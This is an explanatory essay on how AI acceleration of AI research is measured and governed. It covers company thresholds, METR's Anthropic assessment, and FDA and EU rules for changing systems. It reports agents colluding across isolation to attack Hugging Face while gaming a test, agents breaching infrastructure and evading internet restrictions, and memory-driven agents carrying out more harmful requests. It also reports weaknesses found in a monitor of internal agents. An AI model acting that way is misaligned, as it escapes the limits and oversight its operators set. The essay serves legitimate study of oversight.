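Records of people's output avoid some of the problems of relying on memory. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce the code changes in OpenAI's public Codex project. By their estimates, on a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that would take such an engineer more than 24 hours. This method measures the uplift on new tasks, so it can include code that nobody would have written by hand.

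Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, estimates what this means for a researcher's total output. If code output rises by a factor $M$ and researchers used to spend a share $\beta$ of their time coding, the simplest version of the model gives

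$$\text{uplift} = M^{\beta}.$$

With $M = 8$ and half their time spent coding, the uplift is 2.8×. If coding took only a third of their time, it would be 2×. AI-assisted code may also be longer. Kwa uses data from METR's 2025 trial to suggest that it could take about 1.8 times as many lines to do the same job, though the estimate comes from ten programmers and is very uncertain. Correcting for this lowers $M$ to about 4.4 and the uplift to about 2.1×, still with half the time spent coding. Kwa's central estimate is around 2.5×, but others at METR disagree with the analysis.

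Kwa's calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. In the simplest version of the calculation, the staff's median of 4× would be right only if AI also doubled their output on everything else. That is less likely given Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the acceleration as mainly in engineering rather than research judgement. The 4× is therefore probably too high as a measure of value, although it could be accurate for speed.

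The system card also states that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of Anthropic's progress. Individual researchers could still have an uplift above 2×, because progress also depends on computing power. Under a formula that Kwa takes from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher uplift of 2.8× would speed up the company's progress about 1.8×, and an uplift of 4× would speed it up about 2.1×. By that formula, the company's statement fits Kwa's estimate better than the staff's. Anthropic has not published its method, so outsiders can't check how it got from the staff's estimate to its statement about overall progress.

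An operator who overestimates how much time AI saves her may keep giving it work she could do faster herself. An overseer who trusts inflated self-reports will overestimate how fast AI research is accelerating, and will probably be too cautious. Anthropic's 16-person survey could instead lead overseers to underestimate the risk, because its wording and follow-ups made it easier for staff to answer that the model was not yet capable. An overseer who adjusted the survey's results downward to correct for people's usual optimism about AI could underestimate the risk even more.

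## How do AI companies turn measured gains into risk decisions?

The leading AI companies have committed in writing to treat certain gains in capability as warnings. They usually set a threshold capability. Once a model has it, the company must strengthen its safeguards or at least explain publicly why the danger is still low. For hacking or biology, testers can give a model tasks to see whether it reaches the threshold. It is harder to test whether AI is speeding up AI research, because the company has to measure its own rate of progress and then decide how much of any change AI caused.

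### Why speed counts as a risk

Faster research is dangerous mainly because safety work takes time. If a company needs three months to test a model and fix the problems it finds, moving from a new generation every year to one every four months cuts its spare time per generation from nine months to one.

AI's help makes new generations arrive faster and faster only if each generation speeds up research by a larger factor than the work needed for the next one grows. Suppose a generation takes 12 months to build. If it makes research 1.5 times as fast and the next generation needs 1.2 times as much work, the next one takes 12 × 1.2 / 1.5 = 9.6 months, and the two after that take 7.7 and 6.1 months if the same ratios hold. This is recursive self-improvement. But if each generation makes research only 1.2 times as fast and the next needs 1.5 times as much work, the wait grows to 15 months and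 then to almost 19, even though AI is still speeding up research. METR's *Notes* include a July 2026 piece by Whitfill and Cunningham on research into whether the feedback is strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have promised

Anthropic's current definition dates from July 2026 and has two conditions, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is AI's automation of research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

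OpenAI and Google DeepMind use different tests. The table shows the tests from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version).

| Company and level | What counts as crossing it |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI, High | A model that helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer, compared with 2024 |
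| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automated AI research, or a generation's improvement in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use has substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates |
| Google DeepMind, automation | A model that can replace any Google team working on better AI, at similar cost |

A measured doubling would therefore meet the first half of Anthropic's definition but fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. Whether it would meet Google DeepMind's standard depends on what "substantially" means. OpenAI's framework may have changed, since Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules.

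The consequences also differ by company. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI promised to tighten security at the High level and to halt further development at the Critical level until it had worked out adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's levels require better protection against theft of the model and a written argument that using it is safe, including for large-scale use inside the company. Anthropic once promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported then that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its policy now relies on published risk reports and safety plans.

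All three companies judge for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation, the leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, is also one of its founders. Anyone in such a position has a reason to conclude that the company is still well short of the threshold, because crossing it can mean expense, delay or political attention.

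### Why a doubling is hard to attribute

A company's models improve because it trains them with more computing power and because its researchers find better methods. The researchers get more done when there are more of them, when they can run more experiments and when AI helps. At a fast-growing company, computing power, the number of researchers, the number of experiments and the help from AI all increase at the same time.

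Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year on a capability index, half from more computing power for training and half from better methods. The pace then rises to 29 points. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, it still supplies 7.5 points a year, so better methods must supply the other 21.5, nearly three times as many as before. METR considered a large acceleration surprising in principle for much the same reason. Further gains get harder to find and progress depends partly on computing power, so the other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast.

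AI is only one way to get that growth. Suppose research output is the square root of the product of two numbers, the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments. A company that doubles its staff and quadruples its computing power for experiments multiplies its output by √(2 × 4), or about 2.8, without help from AI. If another company keeps both constant but AI makes its researchers eight times as productive, its output also grows by a factor of about 2.8. Anyone who sees only the models' scores can't tell these companies apart.

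More computing power can also provide more AI help with research. Agents run on chips, so a company with ten times as many chips can put ten times as many agents to work. Zvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose estimate that AI companies use something like 10,000 times more computing power to run their own AI than members of the public do. Anthropic's definition separates automation by AI from growth in compute, but running extra agents on extra chips involves both.

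### Anthropic's own figures

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. According to the index, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. If those models overrate AI's part in a project, the 26% figure is too high. The rise since February is more reliable than the figure itself, provided the same model rated both months the same way.

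The share of work AI does also doesn't measure how much faster a project goes. If AI takes over 26% of a project and does it instantly, while people do the other 74% at their usual speed, the project goes 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. If AI also makes people 1.5 times as fast at their part, the project goes about twice as fast. But the index could rise without any speed-up. If people do the same 100 tasks as before and Claude adds 35 that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude leads 26% of the total and the original research goes no faster.

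Extrapolating the index could greatly underestimate how long full automation will take, because companies tend to automate the easiest work first. Zvi quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. This projection assumes that the rest of the work is about as easy to hand over as the first quarter was.

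Anthropic did not treat the 26% as a doubling, and it reported no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI in a September system card. According to Zvi, that month's card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times.

In the first week of November, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, it told investors in its registration document that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, Cotra reports. US securities law can make a company liable for leaving an important risk out of such a document, which encourages companies to mention anything that might happen. The statement could also appeal to investors, since it means the product is improving very fast. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the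 sale could be the largest initial share offering ever.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published an outside estimate the same week in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's records and held some 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Zvi quotes METR's summary of what its staff could see, which included test scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, and the efficiency of Anthropic's training methods over time. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building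 AI* (2026).

METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of the unreleased models behind the estimate. METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because of these models' scores.

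Other reasonable choices give other answers.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate compared with earlier progress |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's early scores may understate how fast it was already improving, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks than Anthropic did, which would make the all-developer comparison the less reliable of the two, and 1.9 could be accurate. Deciding between these explanations matters more than narrowing the confidence interval, which covers only statistical noise within one analysis.

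METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Researchers told METR that AI mostly speeds them up as an assistant and can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though some of them saw "signs of life".

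In informal polls, staff using the company's best internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. Infobae notes that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into them. Even if the answers were accurate, they would be compatible with a doubling of the company's overall pace. Under the square-root formula above, a twelvefold gain in researchers' productivity with no extra experiments would raise research output by a factor of 3.5, and the overall pace by less.

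METR also looked for anything that would stop the acceleration, and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or computing power would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the possible limits changed several times as it got more information, and it isn't confident that it has found them all. The project's staff disagreed about the pace, though METR writes that most of them now think a doubling is likely.

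### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment. The full version was about 100 pages long, and the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say which findings depended on redacted material. It concedes that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than they should for a question this important.

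McCandlish defended the redactions on the day of publication, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show other companies how to go faster, worsening the risk METR was assessing.

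Publishing the evidence could speed up rivals if it shows which techniques make research faster. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, so an outsider can't tell how much of the secrecy is for safety. One compromise would be to show the evidence only to people who can't use it to compete. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena it.

Zvi also reads the redactions as a sign that METR's hidden case for acceleration is stronger than its public one. That may be true, but METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it. The missing evidence alone is not a reason to raise or lower the estimate.

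METR has interests of its own. It takes no payment for risk assessments, but according to its *Featured Research* page, it uses access and tokens (units of AI use) provided by Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. METR would be much less useful if companies stopped giving it access, and it admits that criticising redactions could affect future access. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

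Anthropic also narrowed the scope midway through by dropping a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion on this. The check would have helped an overseer judge whether safety work was keeping up, though it would not have changed the estimate of acceleration.

### Has Anthropic crossed its line?

Cotra concludes from the published figures and the text of Anthropic's policy that the company has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. McCandlish was more cautious, writing that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it is hard to say exactly how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including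 where it stands against its policy.

Their answers could differ even if they agreed on every measurement. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, it contributes about 0.72 of the 0.9 by which the new rate exceeds the old one, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Anthropic could then truthfully report that AI had not doubled its rate of progress, even though the overall rate had nearly doubled. The definition, as Cotra paraphrases it, is easier to satisfy because it requires only that overall progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible explanation.

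The ratio also depends on the baseline. METR compared current progress with average progress from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's policy specifies the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The ratio should be lower than METR's if Anthropic improved faster than that average during some earlier stretch, and higher if AI was already speeding up research in 2025, because METR's baseline would then be too high.

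An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't show whether the true rate is above or below 2. If Anthropic waited until the bottom of the interval passed 2, and the interval stayed proportionally as wide, the estimate would have to reach about 2.5, which is too late for an early warning. The policy covers acceleration that the company expects as well as acceleration it has observed, so the company doesn't need that much certainty.

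Some critics doubt the acceleration itself, or at least its shape. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's scores in several ways. One version fits the data quite well with a jump when Claude Mythos arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Mythos belongs to a class of larger models than Opus, so on this reading part of the year's gain came from a one-time increase in size, which would not be evidence that next year's progress will be as fast. dprkay does not dispute some acceleration since the jump, and accepts METR's case against a jump alone.

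A related objection concerns spending. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time of writing. More revenue pays for more computing power. METR says that growth in training compute did not speed up. But money also buys experiments and agents' working time, and METR's 80% is a guess about how to separate those effects. Readers can't test the guess because so much of the supporting evidence is missing.

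Naam thinks benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work, and adds that Anthropic has not released real-work data as detailed as OpenAI's and Google's. METR partly agrees. It says its estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and it is unsure what the acceleration means for messier ones. If progress on those has not sped up as much, "overall capabilities" may not have doubled. METR also says it could be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world impact.

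On this evidence, progress on well-specified tasks has probably accelerated, and AI is probably the main reason. The pace is about as likely as not to have doubled. That may be enough for a policy that requires a plausible cause and allows for expected gains, so Cotra's reading of the definition seems more natural. However, that reading doesn't settle how dangerous the company's models are.

METR treated those two questions separately. On the same day, it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also thought that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time. METR's May review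 of the previous report had reached a similar conclusion.

A warning that triggers while the risk is still low is working properly. But when a company's research speeds up and its reporting schedule stays the same, more change goes unexamined between reports. Anthropic published these reports in February and August, and at double speed, six months of research produces about a year of progress at the old rate. By the time METR's review of the August report came out, Anthropic had finished training Model 3 and Model 4, which did not exist on 15 July.

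Cotra also extrapolates what would happen if the acceleration compounds and gets superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year, though she calls this extrapolation naive. Whether this happens depends on whether research speeds up faster than the problems get harder, as described earlier. METR saw no strong limits, which makes this outcome harder to dismiss, but one year of faster progress can't show that the next gain will come sooner. Zvi notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The measurement deserves to be taken more seriously because it surprised them, since they were not looking to confirm what they already believed.

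### How an attack changed OpenAI's judgement

OpenAI's largest changes of course in 2026 followed an incident. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking ability, according to its August technical report. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

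On 19 July, agents in another evaluation breached OpenAI's own research infrastructure, an incident the company described in a report that dprkay links to. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, then spent three weeks probing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found weaknesses in the version in use up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

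An incident like this changes a risk estimate more than adding one failure to the count would. Suppose an attack can succeed only if isolation and monitoring both fail, and each fails in 1% of test runs. If the failures are independent, both happen in one run out of 10,000. But agents skilled enough to get past one safeguard may also be the most likely to get past the other, and in the worst case both fail together in 1% of runs. A company that assumed independence would then have underestimated the risk a hundredfold, even if both failure rates were correct. After the attack, OpenAI had good reason to doubt that its safeguards failed independently.

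On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported. On 18 August, it announced that it had stopped one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical rating, and two days later it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra, with its most powerful hacking abilities restricted.

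OpenAI released the model despite its Critical rating, arguing that the safeguards had improved enough. OpenAI also stood to earn money from the release. Outside investigators had confirmed what went wrong in July, which does not establish that the repairs would hold.

Another failure followed three weeks later, on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and, according to the Press Trust of India, announced a pause in all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

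At the end of September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorisation. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had never exceeded its authorisation in the evaluation that OpenAI built after the July attack. Either that good result did not carry over to the next version, or the evaluation had missed something that other tests detected.

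Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. It later halted its external hacking evaluations and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express. A leading company loses much less from a slowdown that everyone joins than from slowing down alone, and Nvidia earns its money from chips that a slowdown would leave unsold. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the old rate over the weeks before and after Amodei's appeal.

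Outside evaluators are now trying to make such tests safer to run. In September, Haskins and colleagues at METR described a monitor that checks each action an agent takes during an evaluation and can block it. They listed the conditions that must hold for the monitor to work and identified where evidence is still missing.

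## When does a change undo an earlier risk assessment?

When a system changes, some earlier test results may no longer apply, and whoever relied on them has to decide which tests to repeat. Repeating only a few can leave a lot of uncertainty, because showing that a failure is rare takes many trials.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a tester runs a system 300 times and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. A system that fails once in 1,000 runs, for example, has a 74% chance of getting through 300 without failing. The tester can, however, work out the highest failure rate at which such a clean record would still have a 5% chance of happening. If each trial fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

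$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 trials without a failure, she can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. (The same calculation gives the 299 correct outputs that the invoice operator needed.) If an update makes all 300 results irrelevant and she repeats only 60 trials, again without a failure, the limit rises to about 5%. At 200 actions a day, that raises the limit from an average of about two failures a day to about ten, even though the new version may be just as safe as the old one.

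The formula holds only if the trials resemble actual use and don't all test the same thing. If the 300 trials were small variations on five tasks, she might learn little more from them than from five trials. Very rare failures also take far more testing to rule out. To show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 runs, she would need about 30,000 trials without one, which few overseers could repeat for every update.

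### When old results still count

The tester can keep old results if the change could not have affected them. Suppose an update changes only how a system reads invoices in foreign currencies, which make up a fifth of the total. Of her 300 original trials, 240 used domestic invoices and still count. If she repeats the 60 foreign ones without a failure, she again has 300 valid trials in the right proportions, and the limit on the overall failure rate returns to 1%. The limit for foreign invoices alone is 5%.

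This works only if she knows what the change can affect. With ordinary software, a programmer can often trace the effects through the code. Retraining a model adjusts numbers throughout it, and nobody can tell from those numbers which outputs will change.

She can also run both versions on the same inputs. The new version's failure rate can't be higher than the old version's rate plus the share of inputs on which only the new version fails. She has to check answers only where the versions disagree, so she can use thousands of inputs. If the versions agree on 2,990 of 3,000 invoices, she checks the other ten. If the new version is right on all ten, it introduces errors on fewer than about 0.1% of invoices. Adding the old version's limit of about 1% puts the new version's total failure rate below about 1.1%. (Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so their sum holds with at least 90%.) The method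 suits short, definite answers and is harder to use with an agent that takes dozens of steps and rarely does a task the same way twice.

If she can't make either argument, she can give the old results partial weight, as an operator can with her own record. At a weight of one tenth, 300 old trials count as 30. Adding 60 new trials makes 90, and the limit is then 3.3%.

### Agents that became less safe with use

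Agents that learn from their own work can change without an update, so operators may not know when to start doubting old results. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens to safety when an agent stores memories, reorganises its workflow, builds tools or trains itself. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models whose memories came only from harmless tasks.

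The table shows some of the results. Shao's team tested the Qwen models, and Zhao's team tested GPT-4o and Claude.

| What changed | Model | Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory of coding tasks | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory of coding tasks | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow for coding tasks | Qwen2.5-72B | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
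| Workflow for coding tasks | Qwen2.5-72B | Harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% |
| Memory of web tasks | GPT-4o | Harmful browser tasks carried out | 37% | 50% |
| Memory of web tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Harmful browser tasks carried out | 17% | 23% |
| Memory of household tasks | GPT-4o | Harmful household tasks carried out | 21.2% | 29.0% |
| Memory of household tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Harmful household tasks carried out | 30.1% | 39.0% |

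The agent in the first two rows spent three rounds solving ordinary software problems and writing down strategies that worked. Its percentages are consistent with a test of 160 requests, of which it carried out one before it had any of these memories. From that result, an assessor could have concluded with 95% confidence that it would carry out fewer than 3% of such requests. After the three rounds, it carried out about 21%, although the model had not changed.

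Zhao and colleagues think the memories do this because they contain instructions for completing tasks but hardly ever for when to refuse them. To check that longer prompts weren't the cause, the team replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. In this version of the experiment, GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful browser tasks with memories and 38% with the extra instructions, compared with 37% originally. Retrieving more memories at a time also made the agent less safe, even though each memory was harmless.

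In some cases the agent had become more able to carry out unsafe tasks rather than more willing to. The team attributed 39% of Claude's newly unsafe responses on household tasks mainly to memories that corrected its output format. Formatting errors had previously stopped it from completing those tasks. An assessor who counts such failures as safe behaviour will be too optimistic about the next version, because the protection disappears once the agent learns to avoid the errors.

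Harmful behaviour rose in all 21 combinations of model and test, which chance can't plausibly explain, although Claude's six-point rise on browser tasks could be chance on its own. Safety didn't recover with further use, and it kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps. The size of the effect is unknown in newer models and in commercial products with their own memory software.

The workflow result came from a program that rearranged the agent's steps to improve its scores on coding problems. The seemingly harmless workflow it produced had the agent write three solutions and then select one. When the request was for malicious code, the selection step tended to choose the most detailed solution, which could also be the most harmful.

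The evidence on tools is weaker. Across eight models and 25 pairs of tasks, agents that built a tool for one task and reused it for a similar but riskier one behaved unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. This shows that the agents were careless with tools, but without an earlier rate for comparison, it doesn't show that they had become less careful.

Every model that Shao's team tested before and after training on self-generated data became less safe. The decline was gradual in two models that the team tracked over 200 training steps. Later safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original rate.

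Memory can also change an agent suddenly. In a simulated customer service job, an agent's safety held steady for about 50 rounds, then collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it and inferred that refunds earn high ratings. Each checkpoint used only ten test questions, so the change may have been less sudden than it looked. A perfect score on ten questions is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

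Simple countermeasures helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules cut the share of harmful requests it carried out from 20.6% to 13.1%. In Zhao's experiments, letting agents remember their refusals made them safer but also led them to refuse harmless requests. If an operator can delete an agent's memory, doing so is more reliable because it restores the original agent, but it also erases anything useful the agent learned.

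An adapting agent can lose abilities as well as safety. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that agents lost abilities they had already mastered, whether they changed their workflow, skills, model or memory. The average loss from memory changes was small (2.3%), and protecting memories with a reliable record reduced it to 0.7%.

### Changes the FDA reviews in advance

Since December 2022, *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The device must be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't get approval by promising to fix it later.

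The FDA's guidance of December 2024, reissued in August 2025, divides the plan into three parts. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. A modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, including the scores the new version must reach. An impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

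One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it. The retrained version must produce significantly fewer false alarms and may lose only a small, fixed amount of sensitivity (the share of unstable patients the software detects). If it meets both requirements, the manufacturer can release it without a new application, but has to document the change and tell users about the new performance.

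The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the plan allows a loss of no more than 3 percentage points. If the new version detects 54 of 60 unstable patients, it scores 90%, but its true sensitivity could be as low as about 84%. That is below the 87% limit, so it fails. A new version exactly as good as the old one would need to be tested on about 620 such patients to have an 80% chance of passing. The manufacturer therefore avoids an application under the plan but still has to do most of the testing.

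In this example, the manufacturer must compare each new version with the original device, not with the previous version. If each version could instead lose 3 points of sensitivity compared with the one before, five updates could lower sensitivity by 15 points without any version failing its test.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The manufacturer made the update under an authorised plan. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). It also had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients, which guards against an update that improves average performance but makes new errors in one group.

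Most manufacturers do not have such a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%). The FDA is open to plans that let software update itself, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for these updates. But *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on monitoring medical AI that adapts, reports that manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation.

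### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" (defined in Article 3(23)). According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 128*, a system counts as new if its intended purpose changes or if a change, such as a different operating system or software architecture, may affect its compliance with the Act.

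A system can continue to learn after release without a new assessment if the provider determined the resulting changes in advance and covered them in the first assessment. The provider must also describe these changes in the technical documentation.

Article 15(4) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems that learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. For example, a hiring tool might rank graduates of one university highly and then learn from the people employers hired from its list. The tool's own preference would then produce data that seemed to show those graduates were better. The customer service agent that learned to give refunds was in a similar loop.

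None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

An update to a medical device can also require a new assessment under the EU's separate device rules. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the paperwork and cost often lead manufacturers to sell devices whose model never changes. The reform would add change plans like the FDA's.

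### Changes nobody foresaw

The two systems treat a change outside the plan in much the same way, once the manufacturer knows about it. In another version of the FDA's alarm example, the retrained software turns out to predict that a patient will become unstable, which the original couldn't do. The plan contained no test for this, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can offer the feature. In the EU, the new feature would probably change the device's intended purpose and so also require a new assessment. Both requirements would apply even though the software had improved.

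The FDA and the EU AI Act differ more in what counts as foreseen. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes, each with its own test. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act sets no required level of detail for the provider's description. A provider could write that its system "will adapt to users' needs" and later claim that it had foreseen almost anything. An EU document on IPEX, where EU parliaments share documents, listed guidelines on substantial modification as still in preparation.

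The FDA's approach is safer here because a test with a fixed pass mark can stop a bad update even if nobody understands what went wrong. But it catches only the problems that the test measures. The program that reorganised Qwen's workflow searched for better coding scores, and its result would have passed a protocol that tested only coding, even though refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. A plan for an agent should therefore include retests of behaviour that the change is not supposed to affect.

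Neither law helps if nobody notices the change. If an agent stops refusing harmful requests because of what it has stored, no engineer has released anything, so no one has a reason to repeat the test. *AEGIS* notes a similar gap in medicine. The FDA's adverse event database does not capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because that isn't an event anyone has to report.

### Models that suppliers update often

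Both laws work best when the company responsible for a product also decides when it changes. Many products now run on a general-purpose model from a supplier, who may replace it for its own reasons. A device manufacturer can't describe those changes in a plan if it doesn't know what they will be. It could instead base the plan on tests that any replacement must pass, but the FDA asks for plans to describe specific modifications, so it might not accept this. The manufacturer could also keep using the tested version for as long as the supplier offers it.

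The FDA asked for comments on this problem in a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, which is not guidance and changes no rules. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency recognises that generative AI medical devices can change through their prompts, guardrails and retrieval methods as well as their models. It is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that manufacturers may also have to monitor the supplier's underlying model.

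Accepting more uncertainty is reasonable for errors that show up quickly and do little harm. But monitoring detects a severe error only after patients have been exposed to it.

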